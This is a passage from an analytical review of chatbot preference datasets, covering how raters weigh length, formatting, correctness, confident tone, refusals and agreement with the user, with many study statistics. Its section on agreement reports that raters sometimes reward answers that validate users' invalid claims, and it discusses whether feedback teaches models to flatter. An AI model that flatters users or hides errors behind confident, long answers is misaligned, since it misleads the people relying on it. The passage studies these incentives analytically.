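| Grammatical mistakes | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| Correct, but half as long | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |

Crowdworkers lowered their ratings of a correct answer more when its length was halved than when three major errors were added. Their ratings imply that a 100-word answer with major errors would beat a correct 50-word answer 58% of the time. With experts as judges, it would win only 31% of the time.

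The crowdworkers penalised short answers about as much as the experts did, but their penalty for major errors was only a quarter as large (66 rating points against 270). Inattention alone can't explain this difference, because clicking at random more often would have weakened all their preferences by a similar proportion relative to the experts'. People can see an answer's length at a glance but have to read it to find an error.

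When Wu and Aji asked only about accuracy, crowdworkers still rated short answers with major errors almost as high as short correct ones (955 and 963 points). The same change made GPT-4 much less sensitive to length. Its penalty for halving the length of a correct answer fell from 386 points to 42, while its penalty for major errors was still about 400.

The experts' figures are less certain, because each version appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. Elo ratings start at the same value and move apart gradually, so with this few comparisons the gaps between ratings are probably somewhat too small. GPT-4 wrote each version from scratch instead of changing single facts in the correct answer, so the versions differed in more than their errors.

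Later tests suggest that machine judges detect errors but that presentation still affects their verdicts. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) planted increasing numbers of factual errors in answers and had software score their factuality. With the model phi4, the correlation between the level of error and the score was −0.74, so scores fell fairly reliably as errors accumulated. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the judges also read the reasoning that led to each answer. Inserting four true statements that interrupted the reasoning made almost all the judges less likely to accept the answer, so their verdicts depended partly on how smoothly the reasoning read.

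### Confident wording

Unlike Wu and Aji, who varied the errors, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used hidden instructions to make five chatbots answer cautiously or authoritatively, then asked crowdworkers to check the answers on Wikipedia or Google and mark factual errors. They also marked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

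| Instruction to the chatbot | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. If every error the workers marked was real, they caught over half of the errors in the cautious answers but only about one in eleven in the authoritative ones. These shares are rough because the researchers checked no more than about 60 answers for each tone. The rise in the true error rate from 12.5% to 24.6% could be due to chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the workers' low count in the authoritative answers.

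At the rate they were paid, workers had little time to check answers for errors. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

In an earlier experiment on 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues had one group of workers mark ten kinds of error and another group rate overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though at least some workers had noticed them. Using two groups avoids the problem in HelpSteer2, where one person's mistaken impression could affect both judgements.

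The group that marked errors also gave overall ratings, and these followed the marked errors more closely than the other group's ratings did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for errors changes what people value. If so, the extra questions in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref may also have affected the overall choice. But the same people supplied both the error marks and the ratings in that group, so the two would agree more closely even if looking for errors hadn't changed what anyone valued.

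Workers also reported more factual errors in answers that the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong prompt, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Their error reports can therefore reflect a general dislike of an answer rather than its accuracy.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly reports that human evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more fluent and plausible, and that they overestimated the reliability of longer answers even when those were less accurate.

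Given these results, a low weight for correctness may mean either that raters don't mind errors or that they didn't notice them. Under the second explanation, but not the first, correctness should carry more weight in datasets where raters have more time, more knowledge or a way to test the answer.

### Clinicians' votes and safety ratings

Doctors should be better than crowdworkers at finding medical errors. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 votes from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare anonymous answers to medical questions. More than 730 clinicians from over 28 countries compared answers from 13 models.

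The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −2 meant a dangerous or materially misleading answer, and −1 meant a problem that could mislead. The researchers count both as failures.

The paper concludes that preference is a poor guide to safety and describes a negative association between the two across models. For example, GPT-OSS-120B was the most preferred model, but 18.0% of its harmlessness scores were failures, compared with 7.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the second most preferred.

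The evidence for a negative association is weak, however. Elhassan and colleagues report a correlation of −0.61 beside their plot of preference and the harmlessness failure rate, but the correlation across the twelve models in the paper's main table is only about −0.06.

The models were also tested on different cases. Only some models received images such as electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and 86.9% of the answers in that specialty failed on accuracy. A model given many such cases will have a high failure rate even if it does better than the other models on each one.

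Individual votes avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same question. For about 5,160 votes, the voting clinician had also scored both answers.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Equal scores | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

When the two accuracy scores differed, clinicians chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time. On the scale used in Feedback Forensics, that is a strength of about 0.59, far above the 0.17 for structured formatting in Chatbot Arena. Elhassan and colleagues emphasise instead that 39.0% of votes went to an answer no more accurate than its rival, but the scores were equal in nearly all of these votes, so the clinician had to choose on some other basis.

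The strength of 0.59 is probably too high as a measure of how much correctness matters. The same person gave the scores and the vote, and may have rated the preferred answer more generously or missed the same error both times. Clinicians also agreed less with one another about accuracy than about broader qualities such as fairness.

To compare safety with presentation, Elhassan and colleagues predicted the votes from different sets of attributes. They measured success with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the attributes don't help at all and 1 if they predict every vote with certainty. It was 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness, and 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features.

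This small lead doesn't show that clinicians preferred style to safety. Clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, and omitting a warning sign makes a medical answer both less complete and less safe. All the attributes together reached only 0.731, so the two sets overlap in most of what they predict. The researchers don't give a separate figure for length.

Winning answers were longer than losing ones. Longer answers also failed more often, with accuracy failures in 49.6% of long answers and 24.1% of short ones. These findings come from different comparisons, so they don't establish that clinicians chose length at the expense of accuracy. The first compares two answers to the same case. The second compares answers across the whole dataset, where long answers may belong to harder cases, and questions with longer descriptions did have higher failure rates.

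### Reversing which answer is longer

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the lengths of the answers, which the clinical study had left as they were. They first recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to judge answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as analysing a contract or drafting questions for a client.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. Its instructions varied six things together: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position and handling of ambiguity. The researchers planted no legal errors, so the levels differ more in thoroughness and care than in correctness.

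The lawyers preferred the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. But that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases, so these votes can't separate the effect of level from the effect of length.

Twelve of the lawyers later judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one. The researchers set its target length to reverse the gap in word count while keeping its size. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the old weaker one 600, the new version would have about 1,400.

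| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent answer won before | Excellent answer won after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

The excellent answer's win rate fell by 26.7 points overall, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 41.1. It should have fallen by 40.6 points, from 70.3% to 29.7%, if the lawyers had followed only length, and not at all if they had ignored length and the rewriting had changed nothing else. The observed drop is about two thirds of the drop expected from length alone.

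Yang and colleagues use a simple model to express the same idea. The excellent answer wins with probability 0.5 + Q + L before the change and 0.5 + Q − L afterwards, where L is the part associated with length and Q is everything else. Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points, so an excellent answer would win 57.0% of the time against a weaker one of the same length. The share associated with length is 66%, but the interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

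Yang and colleagues say that this share doesn't measure length bias. When Claude had to write 1,400 words instead of 600, it may have added useful legal analysis that it had left out before, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer the longer version. Rewriting an answer to reach a word count could also make it worse in other ways. Either change would break the model's assumption that only the effect of length was reversed.

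The size of the original length gap had no clear effect. The higher-level answer won 64.0% of the comparisons with the smallest gaps and 65.7% with the largest. This is more consistent with lawyers reacting to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is. In MultiPref, too, the advantage of longer answers stopped growing once they were about twice as long as the shorter ones.

To separate length from substance, researchers could instead rewrite answers to be longer without adding information, or shorter without removing any, and have lawyers who don't vote confirm that the content is the same. Hu and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4 and found that repeating an answer three times made it lose.

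### Experts, lay raters and tasks with checkable answers

Of these studies, only Wu and Aji's had experts and lay raters compare the same answers with known errors. Their experts penalised major errors about four times as heavily as the crowdworkers did, measured in log-odds. In MultiPref, by contrast, the strength of factual correctness differed by at most 0.06 between experts and non-experts.

Both results could be right. Anyone who reads carefully will notice the advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day, so Wu and Aji may have measured how carefully annotators read more than how much they knew. MultiPref's answers contain errors the chatbots made on their own, and the language model that rated their correctness may have missed the subtle ones.

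The clinicians' and lawyers' judgements can't show whether specialists differ from other careful readers, because no lay group judged the same answers. The two results can't be ranked against each other either, because the clinicians' 97% concerns accuracy as they perceived it, while the lawyers' 57.0% concerns a constructed difference in quality at equal length. The evidence supports the claim that careful, educated raters penalise glaring errors more than crowdworkers do, but it's too limited to show how much more.

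The evidence from comparing checkable and open-ended tasks is weaker still. For *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 conversations and voted without seeing the original votes. They agreed with those votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa between the original voters and the programmers was 0.61 and 0.72, compared with 0.08 between Wu and Aji's crowdworkers and experts. Checking the result may well bring lay and expert opinion closer together. But the two studies also differed in their voters and answers, and the programmers recorded which program they preferred, not whether it was correct. Often both programs ran successfully and differed only in how they handled input or displayed error messages.

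A checkable task also helps only if people check the answers. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues (2023) in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) tests a machine judge more directly. Software checked answers to 40 mathematics and coding tasks by comparing numbers or running hidden tests, and a language model rated the same answers. Its average rating was 6.07 for answers that passed and 2.45 for those that failed. No human raters took part, and the gap doesn't show whether the judge would prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one.

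Wu and Aji excluded mathematics and coding questions because they take extra effort to judge, and Movva and colleagues excluded them too. Two of the main analyses of what raters prefer therefore lack the tasks on which correctness is easiest to establish. Running hidden tests on the programs in BigCodeArena and adding the results to a regression with length and formatting would estimate the weight of correctness without relying on a rater's impression or a language model's rating.

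## The same attributes measured across datasets: which effects hold and which reverse

Three studies largely avoid the problem of incompatible scales by using the same attributes, the same language model to judge which answer has more of each, and the same statistic across the datasets they compare. If an effect then differs between datasets, the cause is the datasets themselves or a judge that assesses some kinds of answers more accurately than others.

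### Twelve attributes in five datasets, at equal length

Movva and colleagues learn separate features for each dataset, so most feature weights from one dataset have no counterpart in the others. For example, only PRISM has a feature for answering questions about abortion. To compare datasets, they chose twelve attributes general enough to occur in several of them. They used GPT-5-mini to label which answer showed each attribute more in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. They then calculated the change in win rate associated with each attribute at equal length, and dropped an attribute from a dataset if it occurred in fewer than 5% of the pairs.

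Four of the datasets are Chatbot Arena, Anthropic HH, PRISM and Community Alignment. The fifth comes from Reddit, where people wrote the answers as comments on posts. The preferred comment in each pair has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the other.

Raters consistently favour direct, on-topic answers and prefer structured formatting to paragraphs of prose. Directness has a large effect. Concise, direct advice gains 31 points on Reddit, and practical suggestions gain 36 points in Community Alignment. The stability of this effect is not very surprising, since an answer that doesn't address the question is worse by almost any standard. The consistent preference for formatting is more informative, though PRISM's 50-word answers are too short to test it well.

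The effects of tone reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes raise an answer's chance of winning on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but lower it in HH. Arena's voters strongly prefer an informal tone, while PRISM's participants dislike it, and that dislike is the largest of the common effects in PRISM. A critical stance that stresses harms and bad consequences helps on Reddit but hurts in Community Alignment. For these attributes, the effects in Reddit and Arena are usually the opposite of those in HH, PRISM and Community Alignment.

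The separate features give a rough idea of the effect sizes: informal language or slang gains 7 points on Reddit, while a neutral tone without profanity gains 14 in HH. These effects are moderate, and a model trained on both datasets would receive contradictory signals about tone.

Movva and colleagues picked the twelve attributes that they found interesting and worth further study, and attributes are more interesting when they divide datasets. The number of these attributes that reverse is therefore not a good guide to how common reversals are.

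### Forty traits in MultiPref, Chatbot Arena and PRISM

Findeis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 40 traits in about 10,000 comparisons each from MultiPref and Chatbot Arena, and about 8,000 from PRISM. For MultiPref, they combined the expert and non-expert votes. They did not control for length.

The table gives each trait's strength and its κ, which ignores how often the two answers differ on the trait. A κ of 0.35 means that, among pairs that differed on the trait, the answer with more of it won 67.5% of the time.

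| Trait | Strength: MultiPref | Arena | PRISM | κ: MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| More structured formatting | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| More bold and italics | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| More formal language | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
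| More casual language | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| More factually correct | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| More confident | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.06 | −0.18 | −0.04 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 | −0.75 | −0.33 |
| More offensive | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.70 | 0.74 | −0.43 |

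Trait strengths look similar across the three datasets. No trait with a strength of at least 0.10 in one dataset falls below −0.01 in another. Across all 40 traits, the strengths correlate at about 0.83 between MultiPref and PRISM, 0.75 between MultiPref and Arena, and 0.67 between Arena and PRISM. Much of this agreement comes from verbosity and conciseness. Without them, the correlations are about 0.64, 0.65 and 0.51 respectively, so the ranking of the remaining traits is only moderately stable.

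Several traits look different when measured by κ instead of strength. Bold text has almost no strength in PRISM because the two answers differ in their use of it in only 2% of pairs. In those pairs, perhaps 160 of them, the answer with more bold text won about two thirds of the time. With so few pairs, the true κ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, so PRISM's participants may like bold text as much as MultiPref's raters do.

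Bold text has its smallest effect per pair in Arena. The two answers differ in how much bold text they contain in 60% of Arena pairs, and the answer with more wins 56.5% of those pairs. One reason could be that both answers in Arena often contain some bold text, so the difference is small, such as twelve passages against ten. In MultiPref, the comparison may more often be between an answer with some bold text and one with none.

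The effect of politeness differs more clearly between datasets. In Arena, the two answers differ in politeness in 42% of pairs, so voters have many chances to reward it, but the more polite answer wins barely more than half of those pairs, compared with about 70% in MultiPref.

For verbosity, too, how often the two answers differed doesn't explain the different win rates across datasets. The judge identified a more verbose answer in at least 94% of pairs in every dataset, and that answer won 67.5% of those pairs in MultiPref, 58% in Arena and 63.5% in PRISM. The size of the length gaps may still differ, since PRISM limited the length of its answers.

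Arena's κ is just under half of MultiPref's for verbosity, structured formatting and the use of examples, but 69% of it for factual correctness, a quarter for bold text and almost nothing for politeness. Arena's voters may be less consistent than paid raters, which would shrink every κ by about the same proportion. That fits the first three traits but can't explain such uneven ratios across all six, so the two datasets must also differ in their raters' tastes, or in prompts and answers that bring out different tastes.

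The largest reversals involve rare traits. The more offensive answer won 87% of the time in Arena but lost 85% of the time in MultiPref, though the judge found a difference in offensiveness in only 70 of 10,000 Arena comparisons. Refusals won 59% of their comparisons in MultiPref, about a third in PRISM and an eighth in Arena. MultiPref took some of its prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so it may contain more requests that a chatbot ought to refuse.

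Of the 40 traits, 16 have a positive κ in one dataset and a negative κ in another. Several of these values are close to zero or come from few pairs. By the rounded margins of error, only three traits have a strength that is clearly positive in one dataset and clearly negative in another: casual language, avoiding harmful information and ending with a follow-up question. None of the three has a strength more than 0.05 from zero.

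### Why the two studies leave different impressions

The results from Movva and colleagues suggest that preferences vary greatly across datasets and often reverse, while Findeis and colleagues describe the strengths as similar overall, with exceptions. Much of this contrast comes from the choice of statistic, since a rare trait always has a low strength but can have a large change in win rate. Strength is more useful for predicting what a model will learn from a whole dataset, while κ or the change in win rate is more useful for judging whether people's tastes differ.

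The datasets also differ, with only Arena and PRISM appearing in both comparisons. Movva and colleagues add Reddit, which consists of human-written comments, and HH, where half the task was to spot the more harmful answer. Findeis and colleagues add MultiPref, whose raters resemble PRISM's in most respects.

Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, where tone is less likely to decide a vote, and used only the best and worst answers from PRISM. Both choices probably enlarge the disagreements about jokes and informality.

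Two results on lists in PRISM appear to conflict. Findeis and colleagues find that when two answers differed in whether they had a numbered list, the one with the list won 73% of the time. Movva and colleagues find that a single general answer without lists or steps gains 5 points at equal length. Lists add words, and longer answers do better in PRISM, so controlling for length should reduce the advantage of lists. It seems unlikely to reverse it, because the more verbose answer wins only 63.5% of the time. The two descriptions also differ, since an answer can be general or lack steps whether or not it has a list. The apparent dislike of lists in PRISM, which would contradict the Community Alignment results, may therefore come from the wording of Movva and colleagues' feature.

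Two Feedback Forensics authors labelled 101 Arena comparisons by hand for ten traits. When they and an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, both saw a difference, Gemini picked the same answer 95% of the time for verbosity, 89% for structured formatting and 87% for politeness. For factual correctness, it picked the same answer only 64% of the time, although the two authors agreed with each other in 90% of cases.

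That 64% is hard to reconcile with the measured κ values, which run from 0.35 to 0.51. If Gemini's errors about correctness were unrelated to the votes, κ could not exceed 2 × 0.64 − 1 = 0.28, even if voters always chose the correct answer. Either the hand-labelled sample, which probably contained only 20 or 30 usable comparisons for this trait, understated Gemini's accuracy, or Gemini tends to label an answer correct when it has other qualities that voters like. Findeis and colleagues found that Gemini's labels for correctness correlate with its labels for verbosity, structure and confidence, and they suspect that the labels exaggerate the connection. The positive sign for correctness is believable in all three datasets, but the size of the effect is not.

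AI judges also disagree about tone. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as much more polite than GPT-4o (a strength of 0.47), while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as less polite than GPT-4o (−0.22). The two judges also disagreed sharply about how casual some GPT models were. Using one judge for every dataset removes this problem only if the way it rates politeness affects the scores in each dataset in the same way.

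Both studies find that Arena's voters like an informal or casual tone and PRISM's participants dislike it. This agreement is reassuring because the studies used different judges, samples and treatments of length.

The two studies partly agree about uncertainty. Movva and colleagues find penalties for uncertain answers in HH and PRISM, and they find that cautious, noncommittal framing loses 21 points in Arena. Findeis and colleagues find a small penalty in Arena and almost none in PRISM or MultiPref. They measure which answer admits its limits more, which an answer can do while still being useful. Movva and colleagues' features mostly concern answers that are cautious instead of informative.

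### Agreement with the user

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked whether raters reward answers that agree with them. They took conversations from HH, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment in which the user makes a claim, and used the language model Gemini 3 Flash Preview to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly validating it. For Community Alignment, they compared the chosen answer with each of its three alternatives.

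| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The gap equals the strength multiplied by 100. Without ties, the preferred answer is the more agreeable one 59% of the time in both HH and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. HH therefore has a larger gap than Arena only because its answers differ in agreeableness more often.

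Results from two other graders confirm that the gap is positive in all three datasets and smallest in Community Alignment, but they don't confirm the order of HH and Arena. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as grader, the gap is 7.1 points for HH and 10.2 for Arena. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is 9.2 for both.

Community Alignment's low figure isn't due to its many languages, since the English part alone has a gap of 0.7 points. Its mix of claims can't be the whole explanation either, because its gap is smaller than those in the other datasets for most kinds of claim.

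Bhattacharjee and colleagues also had the grader judge whether each claim was valid, because agreement is not always flattery. They recorded how much was at stake and whether the user seemed open to disagreement.

| Conversations | Anthropic HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
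| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Invalid claims, user open to disagreement | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

HH and Arena are almost identical for valid factual claims but 20 points apart for invalid moral claims, where Community Alignment's raters lean slightly the other way (−2.3). The researchers give no margins of error for these groups, and they include any group with more than 100 pairs. With so few pairs, a gap could easily be off by 13 points. Community Alignment's true gap could therefore be zero, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between −2.3 and Arena's +23.4.

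Arena's voters don't always prefer chatbots that endorse their beliefs. When a user makes an invalid claim but seems open to disagreement, the gap in Arena is −3.5 points, so voters, if anything, prefer the answer that challenges the claim. Arena also has the largest share of users who seem closed to disagreement, and these users prefer agreement more strongly even when they are right.

Higher stakes double the gap in Arena but reduce it by three quarters in HH, a difference that an average over all conversations hides. If the HH sample includes the harmlessness part, its high-stakes claims may come disproportionately from conversations in which workers tried to provoke the model, where the answer that goes along with the user usually loses.

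Community Alignment's small average also combines effects in opposite directions. Among its annotators in the United States, the gap is +10.1 points for invalid factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims that users make about themselves. Both figures are uncertain because each comes from fewer than 400 pairs, and the pairs come in groups of three from the same question.

The researchers conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The averages support this conclusion, since preferred answers are only about two percentage points more likely than rejected answers to agree inappropriately in HH and Arena, and 0.1 points in Community Alignment. Moral claims in Arena support it less, because the preference for agreement there is largest when the user is wrong. Findeis and colleagues' results on traits are consistent with this. When one answer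 agreed more with a factually mistaken user, it won 64% of the time in Arena, 46% in PRISM and 32% in MultiPref, though such pairs make up no more than 5% of any dataset.

These gaps are not adjusted for length or for which chatbot wrote the answer. Any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or on a tie, in only 54% to 61% of the HH and Arena pairs they shared. The averages are more reliable than these single verdicts because random errors largely cancel, but averages for the smaller groups are less reliable.

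### Whether people share a short list of preferences

These reversals seem to contradict the claim in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) that 21 categories of preference cover more than 89% of the variation between people. If the same few preferences underlie almost every choice, one might expect attribute weights to be stable across datasets.

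They started from 18,319 Chatbot Arena votes on English conversations with a single question and a clear winner. GPT-4o read each pair and listed preferences that could explain the vote, which gave 4,469 distinct phrases. It then grouped the phrases into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 categories that occurred in at least 1% of the conversations. These are the most common ones, and a conversation can have several:

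| Preference | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% |
| Accuracy | 28.5% |
| Conciseness | 15.3% |
| Relevance | 15.1% |
| Engagement | 11.2% |

The 89% is the share of GPT-4o's phrases that fall into the 21 categories, not the share of votes that the categories would predict. High coverage is easy to reach with broad categories, since almost any better answer is in some way clearer or more relevant.

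Vodrahalli and colleagues also asked 50 people to explain 20 such votes each. They picked GPT-4o's explanation from the options more than 70% of the time and "other reasons" only 8% of the time. But they were explaining strangers' choices after learning which answer had won. Their agreement shows that GPT-4o's explanations are plausible, but it is much weaker evidence that they are the voters' true reasons.

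Even if the list is right, it shows only which attributes matter, not how much. GPT-4o was told to phrase every preference as wanting more of something, so thoroughness and conciseness appear as separate preferences. The list would therefore perfectly fit both a dataset in which everyone wants long answers and one in which everyone wants short ones, even though length would have opposite weights in the two.

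The study itself contains evidence that the weights vary. In conversations about computing, accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness are the most common preferences, and humour and engagement hardly appear. In the arts and humanities, humour, engagement and originality come up more often than usual. The study also ranks the chatbots separately by the votes attributed to each preference. GPT-4 is the best model overall but comes third for conciseness, for which GPT-3.5 ranks first, so voters who cared more about conciseness would produce a different leaderboard from the same answers.

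All the votes come from one arena, so the study can't show that its list of 21 categories carries over to other datasets. One test would be to have GPT-4o explain the votes in HH, PRISM and Community Alignment, then count how many explanations fit the list. I expect most would fit, but because the categories are broad enough to hide more specific effects. For example, Community Alignment's large penalty for bringing up sustainability would probably be counted under "relevance".

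### Attributes by sign, size and confidence

The table combines these comparisons with the results from single datasets. Confidence is higher where different instruments agree and the estimate is based on many pairs. Win rates are for pairs whose answers differ on the attribute. "Points" are changes in win rate at equal length unless otherwise noted.

| Attribute | Sign across datasets | Size | Confidence |
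|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, on-topic answer | Positive throughout | Often large: +31 points on Reddit, +36 in Community Alignment | High |
| Factual correctness, as AI judges see it | Positive throughout | Wins 68% to 76% in Arena, MultiPref and PRISM | High for the sign, low for the size |
| Structured formatting | Positive where answers contain much of it; disputed for lists in PRISM | Wins 62% to 75% without length control | High for the sign, low for the size |
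| Length | Positive in Arena, MultiPref and PRISM; close to zero in Community Alignment and HelpSteer2 | Wins 58% to 68% in the first three | High that the size varies |
| Expressed uncertainty | Mostly negative; about zero in MultiPref | −10 points in PRISM, −14 in HH | Moderate |
| Politeness | Positive in MultiPref and PRISM, zero in Arena | Wins 50% to 70% | Moderate, because AI judges disagree about it |
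| Agreement with the user | Positive in HH and Arena, close to zero in Community Alignment | Gap of 1.5 to 10.6 points without length control | High for the averages, low for particular kinds of claim |
| Informal tone | Reverses: positive in Arena and on Reddit, negative in PRISM | Casual answers win 60% in Arena, 35% in PRISM | High that the sign changes |
| Refusal | Reverses: negative in Arena and PRISM, slightly positive in MultiPref | Wins 13% to 59% | High for Arena and PRISM, moderate for MultiPref |
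| Offensiveness | Reverses: positive in Arena, negative in MultiPref and PRISM | Wins 87% in Arena, 15% in MultiPref | Moderate, because such pairs are rare |

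## Which part of the collection protocol explains the differences

The more casual of two answers wins 60% of the time in Chatbot Arena and 35% in PRISM. The datasets differ in their prompts, chatbots, interfaces and raters, and any of these could explain the 25-point gap.

Comparing Arena with PRISM cannot show which part of the collection protocol explains their differences, because the two datasets differ in all four parts (prompts, response pool, interface and instructions, raters and incentives). Even if each part had only two versions, there would be 16 possible combinations, and Arena and PRISM would cover two of them. The gap between them could come from one part, from several together, or from several that partly cancel. More votes would measure the gap more precisely but would not separate these causes. To do that, researchers would need to collect data for one of the missing combinations,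 for example by having PRISM's participants judge Arena's pairs.

The effect of one part of the protocol can also depend on the others. Suppose careful raters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 75% of the time, and careless raters 55% of the time. Replacing the careless raters with careful ones then changes many votes if pairs often contain one correct and one wrong answer, but this difference in accuracy has no effect if both answers are always correct. So when two datasets differ in both their raters and their answer pairs, the share of the difference in results that comes from the raters has no single value.

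### Prompts and response pool

The split by task in Compar:IA comes closest to isolating the effect of prompts, because the website and the set of chatbots stay the same. Code blocks raise an answer's odds of winning on coding tasks and lower them on writing tasks. But people who ask for code may differ from people who ask for essays, and the chatbots' answers differ too. A better test would give the same raters prompts drawn at random from two datasets.

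The study of legal work is a better test of the response pool's effect than a comparison of PRISM and Community Alignment. In the legal study, twelve lawyers judged the same tasks again after the researchers had made the weaker answers longer than the stronger ones. PRISM and Community Alignment shared an instruction and used very different answers, but their prompts also differed, so either the answers or the prompts could explain a difference in their results.

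Those votes show how much the apparent effect of length can depend on the answers. The longer answer won about 70% of the time before the change and 56% afterwards. An analyst who looked only at length would estimate log-odds of 0.86 from the first round and 0.25 from the second, a drop of about 70%. The lawyers and tasks were the same in both rounds, but the lawyers had already seen the excellent answers by the second round, and the rewriting may have changed the quality of the weaker ones.

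### Interface and instructions

HelpSteer2 comes closest to testing whether the form of the judgement matters. The same annotators graded each response and chose directly between pairs, and their grades and choices disagreed in about a fifth of pairs. They gave both in one sitting, so the true effect of the form is probably larger.

Instructions can have a larger effect. Reward models trained on one half of Anthropic HH did worse than chance on the other half, where workers had the opposite task. The prompts also differed between the halves, so the reversal can't be attributed entirely to the instructions.

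*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared six rating interfaces on tasks that included judging text summaries. It examined decision times, the number of interactions and how often people expressed indifference, which two interfaces didn't allow. These outcomes show how people use an interface, but not whether it makes them care more about length or correctness.

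Even a small demand for extra work can change what people report. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Workers who had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong marked fewer figures, and left more real errors unmarked, than workers who didn't have to. An interface for comparing chatbots could similarly reduce the measured weight of correctness if it asked raters for an explanation only when they reported a factual error.

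### Raters, pay and effort

In MultiPref, experts and non-experts judged the same answers, and the experts favoured verbosity slightly less. The groups differed in knowledge, but they may also have differed in pay, motivation and the care they took.

Unpaid visitors to the arenas lose little by skimming, but they usually typed the question themselves, so they may want the answer. Someone who needs working code has a reason to notice when it doesn't run, but a paid worker judging a stranger's prompt doesn't have that reason. Clinicians and lawyers may be careful out of professional pride, regardless of pay. No comparison separates the effect of these motives from the effect of what each group knows.

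Payment per item gives workers a reason to hurry. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, also collected choices from real people and paid them $0.25 per pair. It aimed for $15 an hour and assumed that a comparison takes about a minute. A worker who spends three minutes checking a fact earns $5 an hour, while one who picks the longer answer after 20 seconds earns $45. Workers first had to complete a paid qualification round of 24 pairs, but this can't ensure that they stay careful later.

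Annotators paid by the hour don't earn less for working carefully, though employers still expect a certain pace. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), that pace depended heavily on whether annotators had to explain their preferences.

| Task | Pairs per hour | Time per pair | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
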